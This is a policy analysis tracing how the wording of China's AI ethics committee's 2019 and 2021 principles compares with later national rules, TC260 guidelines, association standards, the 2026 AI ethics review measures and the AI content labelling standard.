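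TC260's other major publication of 2026, version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, treats similar concerns as matters of safety. It came out on 14 September, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the framework series carries out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the 2024 standards plan also cited. None of the headings in TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) mentions ethics, though its principles include agile governance and preventing loss of control. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

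### Association standards and an unconfirmed national standard

Associations have been quicker to put ethics in the title of a standard. On 29 June 2025 a youth entrepreneurship association in the Conghua district of Guangzhou published T/EI 7491-2025, *生成式人工智能的道德设计规范*, on the ethical design of generative AI. It took effect the same day and covers design, development, deployment and use. A company and four colleges and universities, all from Zhejiang province, drafted it. The standard is weak evidence of the national standards bodies' views.

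Two more drafts, both from January 2026, come from a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi, a region in southern China. One covers how to evaluate the ethics and security of AI algorithms in finance. The other, *Ethical Governance Guidelines for Industrial Applications of Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, is broader and tries to turn ethical principles into requirements.

Under the broader draft, outside experts should make up at least 30% of a company's ethics body. Companies should check all their training data for bias, keep development records for at least five years, reassess high-risk applications at least every six months and respond to users' reports within 48 hours. An auditor could verify all of these requirements, but the drafters only ask companies to keep skewed data within a "relatively low range", without giving a number or a way to measure it.

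Despite the drafting rules, this draft also lists the Ethical Norms as a binding reference, along with nine other laws, regulations and policy documents. The federation described the norms as a 2024 revision by MOST and five other ministries. That revision is unconfirmed, and MOST's website still carried the committee's 2021 text on 11 December 2024.

The same list includes "GB/T 44796-2023", supposedly a national standard on assessing the ethical risks of AI. If it existed, it would be the clearest sign that AI ethics had reached the level of national standards. But the number has turned up nowhere else, and the draft is unreliable. Its closing section, on data sharing between hospitals, is unrelated to the rest of the text and was probably left over from another document. The entry should not count as a national standard until somebody finds the number in SAC's official catalogue.

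The confirmed documents devoted to AI ethics are guides, guidelines and association texts. None of them is a national standard, although MIIT put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 in August 2026. One national standard, GB/T 46347-2025, covers a related subject, how well an organisation manages AI risk. A project on ethical risk assessment or ethics review may well be under way, since the 2024 plan called for both.

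## How far the committee's wording reached later rules and guidelines

The committee's wording could also have spread through government rules, or through guidelines such as TC260-005, without becoming a national standard. The main rules on research ethics since 2022 don't name the committee or either of its documents, so the evidence for its influence is similar wording. That evidence is weak when the shared words are as common as "fairness", and stronger when two documents share an unusual phrase or list the same items in the same order.

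### Five lists of principles

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, available in English as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The opinions cover all research, from animal experiments to AI, and contain five principles. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other government bodies announced measures for the ethics review of AI, with seven principles in Article 3. TC260-005 followed in May with nine principles.

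The table groups the principles by theme, and the numbers show each principle's position in its original list. The Chinese wording comes from the committee's 2019 text, MOST's copy of the Ethical Norms and Xinhua's copy of the 2022 opinions. The wording for the two 2026 documents comes from English translations in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* and by SESEC, so any match with them is in meaning and order, and the exact Chinese characters may differ.

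| Theme | Governance Principles, 2019 | Ethical Norms, 2021 | Opinions, 2022 | Review measures, 2026 | TC260-005, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | 1. 和谐友好 | 1. 增进人类福祉 | 1. 增进人类福祉 | 1. Human well-being | 1. Human well-being |
| Right to life | – | – | 2. 尊重生命权利 | 2. Life and rights | 2. Right to life |
| Fairness | 2. 公平公正 | 2. 促进公平公正 | 3. 坚持公平公正 | 3. Fairness and justice | 3. Fairness |
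| Controlling risk | – | – | 4. 合理控制风险 | 4. Controlling risks | 4. Managing risks |
| Openness | – | – | 5. 保持公开透明 | 5. Openness and transparency | 5. Openness and transparency |
| Privacy | 4. 尊重隐私 | 3. 保护隐私安全 | – | 6. Privacy and security | 6. Privacy and security |
| Control of AI | 5. 安全可控 | 4. 确保可控可信 | – | 7. Controllable and trustworthy AI | 7. Control and trustworthiness |
| Responsibility | 6. 共担责任 | 5. 强化责任担当 | – | – | – |
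| Agile governance | 8. 敏捷治理 | – | – | – | 8. Agile co-governance |
| Inclusive sharing | 3. 包容共享 | – | – | – | 9. Inclusive and shared benefits |
| Open collaboration | 7. 开放协作 | – | – | – | – |
| Ethical literacy | – | 6. 提升伦理素养 | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the theme has no heading of its own. The 2022 opinions, for example, mention privacy under the right to life.

The seven principles of the 2026 measures repeat the five from 2022 in their original order and add two at the end. Those two match the third and fourth headings of the Ethical Norms, also in order. The Norms are the closest match among the earlier texts in the table because only their headings pair privacy with security and control with trustworthiness. The drafters probably started from the 2022 list, which covers science in general, and added what they thought AI needed.

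However, the drafters did not settle on these two at once. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), had eight principles: the five from 2022, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and respect for intellectual property. Accountability is also a heading in the Norms, which helps the case for influence. But the draft left out privacy, which would be odd if the drafters were working from the committee's list. Eleven government and scientific bodies produced the draft, and they may just have negotiated over terms they all already knew.

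TC260-005 repeats the seven principles of the measures in the same order. TC260 opened its consultation two weeks after MIIT announced the measures, so it probably took the principles from the measures. If the principles originally came from the committee, they reached TC260 indirectly.

Both principles that TC260 added resemble ones in the committee's 2019 Governance Principles. The first, "agile governance", is little help in tracing the source, because by 2026 it was also in Article 5 of the Norms and in the 2022 opinions, and TC260 could have taken it from any of the three. The second, inclusive and shared benefits, is more distinctive because TC260 explains it as "rejecting monopolies". The Governance Principles likewise put their warning against data and platform monopolies under the heading of inclusivity and sharing. The Norms cover the two subjects in separate articles, and the 2022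 opinions don't mention monopolies. This is the best sign that the Governance Principles shaped the guideline, though it rests on two words in a summary.

### Where the 2022 principles came from

MOST published a draft of the 2022 opinions on 28 July 2021, two months before the committee's Norms came out. The draft, translated in CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), already has the same five principles as the final opinions, as well as agile governance. So although the final opinions came out six months after the Norms, and both texts begin with human well-being in identical characters, this doesn't show that the opinions borrowed from the Norms.

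The published Norms therefore can't be the source of the five. A MOST department wrote the draft while the committee linked to the ministry was preparing its code, so the committee may have borrowed from the ministry, or the same people may have advised both. But the committee had already used the term "agile governance" in 2019.

The opinions also called for new ethics norms and guidelines in life science, medicine and AI, without mentioning that the committee had just written some for AI. They called for better standards on ethics, and for the government to promptly turn important ethical norms into laws and regulations. The rules on ethics review came about in the second way.

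### The general review measures of 2023

In September 2023 MOST and nine other bodies issued general measures for the ethics review of science and technology, which took effect on 1 December. Article 3 repeats the five principles of 2022 word for word. Organisations working on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. It must have at least seven members, including men and women, experts in technology, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation.

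One passage in these measures is close to the Norms in Chinese. Article 15 covers the "design, implementation and application" (设计、实现、应用) of algorithms, models and systems, which should be fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable. Article 12 of the Norms names the same three stages and then lists transparency, reliability and controllability, all in the same order but with two other qualities in between. The 2022 opinions have no such passage. MOST led the 2023 measures and had put the Norms on its website, so the drafters may well have reused the phrase. But design, implementation and application are also a natural way to divide software work.

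### How the 2026 measures work

The 2026 measures apply this general system to AI. The ten bodies adopted them on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that MIIT announced them on 3 April. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

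The duty to have an ethics committee probably applies only to organisations doing sensitive research, because Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rule, which covers only that research. Geopolitechs concludes that the duty applies to every university, research institution and company developing AI. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to an ethics service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up.

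Suppose a company wants to build an AI companion for lonely pensioners. Before starting, the project leader gives the ethics committee a plan covering the algorithms, the sources of data, the tests and the intended users. The application also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. At least five members of the committee then meet to consider six questions:

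| Criterion | What the reviewers consider | Closest articles in the Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do the benefits justify the risks? | 3 |
| Fairness and justice | Did the developers choose their data sensibly and guard against bias and "algorithmic exploitation"? | 3 and 13 |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can the system cope with extreme situations, and can users intervene? | 3, 12 and 17 |
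| Transparency and explainability | Do the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | 12 and 16 |
| Accountability and traceability | Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models at each stage? | 3 and 12 |
| Privacy protection | Do the developers protect private data when they collect, store and use it? | 3 and 11 |

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, though complex cases can take longer. The company has three working days to appeal, and if the appeal is well founded, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The committee also checks on the project, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it if the risks change. Low-risk projects need only two reviewers, and emergency reviews should normally take no more than 72 hours.

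Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that pose a risk to safety or health.

All three were already on the list attached to the 2023 measures. The AI companion could fall into the first group. If it did, the company would apply to the local authorities once its own committee had approved the project. The authorities would appoint a panel of at least five experts and reply within 30 days. The company's committee would then make the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

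Services such as generative AI that already need to register with the government or get its approval may not need the second review if that process includes ethical requirements. Geopolitechs also describes a duty to submit proof of ethics review when registering an algorithm, but its translation of the measures contains no such article.

### Comparing the measures with the Norms

The six review criteria are closer to the Norms than the seven principles are. Five of them correspond to headings in Article 3 of the Norms, and the sixth, transparency, corresponds to Article 12. Ethical literacy is the only Article 3 heading without a matching criterion, but the measures promote it separately in Article 7. The final version is closer to the committee's list than the 2025 draft was, because the draft left privacy out of the criteria and combined well-being with staff qualifications in one item.

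The measures are also clearer than the Norms about who should control an AI system. Reviewers ask whether users, not just "humans" in general, can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. But this doesn't give users a right to stop the system whenever they want.

The most striking match in wording is between the first articles of the Norms and the 2026 measures. The committee wrote in the Norms that it wanted to promote "fairness, justice, harmony and safety" (公平、公正、和谐、安全). The 2026 measures list the same four aims in the same order, followed by "responsible innovation". Article 1 of the 2023 measures also includes "responsible innovation", but the list of four isn't in those measures or in the 2022 opinions. The drafters may have combined wording from the Norms and the 2023 measures, but each of the four words is common in Chinese official writing, so they could also have arrived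 at the same list on their own.

Article 1 also lists the law on scientific and technological progress, the 2022 opinions, the 2023 measures and "other relevant laws, regulations, and provisions" as the legal basis of the measures, but does not name the Norms. The drafters had no need to cite the Norms, which are not a law, and could still have borrowed from them. But without a citation, a company disputing a review decision would have little reason to consult the committee's text.

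The committee also has no role in running the system. MOST coordinates the supervision of science ethics nationwide, while MIIT and other departments are responsible for the ethics of AI. The two ministries jointly maintain the list of projects that need a second review. MOST interprets the 2023 measures, but MIIT and other departments interpret those of 2026, so authority over AI ethics has moved towards MIIT. Breaches can be penalised under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

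### City trials and the call for standards

Article 4 of the measures calls for a system of AI ethics standards to be "established and improved" at international, national, industry and association levels. This is the most direct call for ethics standards in any of the rules. The wording also suggests that the ministries didn't think such a system was complete in April 2026. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, listed incomplete standards among the problems companies faced in governing AI ethics, along with a lack of technical methods and professional tools.

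The next month MIIT began a pilot programme in provinces and province-level cities that already had national pilot zones for the AI industry. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), local authorities are to refine their review rules, help organisations form ethics committees, explore setting up service centres, carry out reviews and turn what they learn into technical standards. 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported that MIIT said in August it was organising ethics review and services in several cities. Neither report gave results or named a standard from the trials.

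If the trials work as planned, a future standard could be based on problems that reviewers found in individual cases, such as developers keeping too few logs. Its drafters would then have more to work from than the Norms offer. Some of the committee's ideas could still reach the standard through the six criteria, but it would be very hard to trace their origin.

### The labelling standard

China's mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, which sets out how companies should label AI-generated content, overlaps with Article 16 of the committee's Norms. Under Article 16, suppliers should clearly tell users when a product uses AI, and label its functions and limits. The rules behind the standard came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so the overlap doesn't show that the committee's ethical norm became a standard.

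In November 2019, before the Norms were issued, the regulator and two other departments issued rules for online audio and video that required anyone who made fake recordings with deep learning to label them conspicuously. The regulator's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI has generated or altered, extended labelling to machine-written text, cloned voices and swapped faces. The 2023 rules on generative AI services referred back to those labelling requirements, and that August TC260 published a practice guideline on how to apply labels. In March 2025 the regulator and three other departments issued detailed measures on labelling, which took effect on 1 September together with the national standard.

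The duties in Article 16 and the standard also differ. Under Article 16, the supplier of an AI tool that ranks job applicants should disclose that it uses AI and explain its limits. If the tool generates no text, images or sound, the standard doesn't apply. Article 16 is about the users of a product, whereas the standard requires a faked video to have a visible label for everyone who watches it and hidden information in the file about its origin. The standard doesn't require anyone to explain what an AI system can't do.

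GB 45438-2025 could not have listed the Norms as a binding reference, and it is unconfirmed whether an optional bibliography mentions them. The regulator had required labels on faked recordings almost two years before the committee wrote Article 16, so even if a bibliography does mention the Norms, they can at most have added support for an existing policy.

The labelling case shows how a duty can become a mandatory standard in China. A regulator with power over companies first made labelling compulsory, and TC260 then worked out the technical details, starting with a practice guideline. Ethics review now has compulsory rules but no comparable standard yet.

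### Were they all drawing on the same principles?

These documents might be similar for reasons unrelated to the committee. Fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability were standard themes in AI ethics well before 2021, in China and abroad, and CESI's 2018 white paper had covered most of them. Geopolitechs finds the six review criteria broadly in line with the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. The 2022 opinions also fit an older tradition of research ethics. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American document on research with human subjects, set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

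The committee itself drew on these common ideas and phrases. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published on 25 May 2019, about three weeks before the Governance Principles, called for continuous research on the risks of more advanced AI and for applying principles over the technology's whole life cycle. Both ideas are in the committee's eighth principle. The Beijing principles' lead drafter, Zeng Yi, was also a member of the committee, so the overlap is unsurprising. On 31 May, an alliance of Chinese technology companies and universities published a draft pledge containing the phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控), as New America noted. The committee used the same four characters to head its fifth principle.

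Chinese officials also present their work as part of an international effort. The 2022 opinions call for a system of ethics that suits China's conditions and is in line with international practice. In July 2026 MIIT helped launch an international action plan on AI ethics in Shanghai, and Xinhua placed it within the framework of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. The plan's subjects include agile governance and ethics over AI's whole life cycle. Officials working within that framework could easily produce a list resembling the committee's without consulting the Norms.

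This explanation works well for the themes but less well for particular phrases, such as the four aims in Article 1 of the 2026 measures, or for the way two headings from the Norms follow the five principles of 2022. International principles don't determine the order of items in a Chinese list. That order might come from shared habits of official drafting, especially as MOST was involved in most of these texts, and this would be hard to distinguish from direct borrowing.

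The 2026 measures most likely take their framework from the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures, and some of their wording from the Norms, which the drafters may have used directly or picked up through colleagues. Earlier drafts or notes from the drafting meetings could show whether the wording came from the Norms. Without those records, it is reasonable to guess that a few phrases did, but there is no need to assume that the themes as a whole did.
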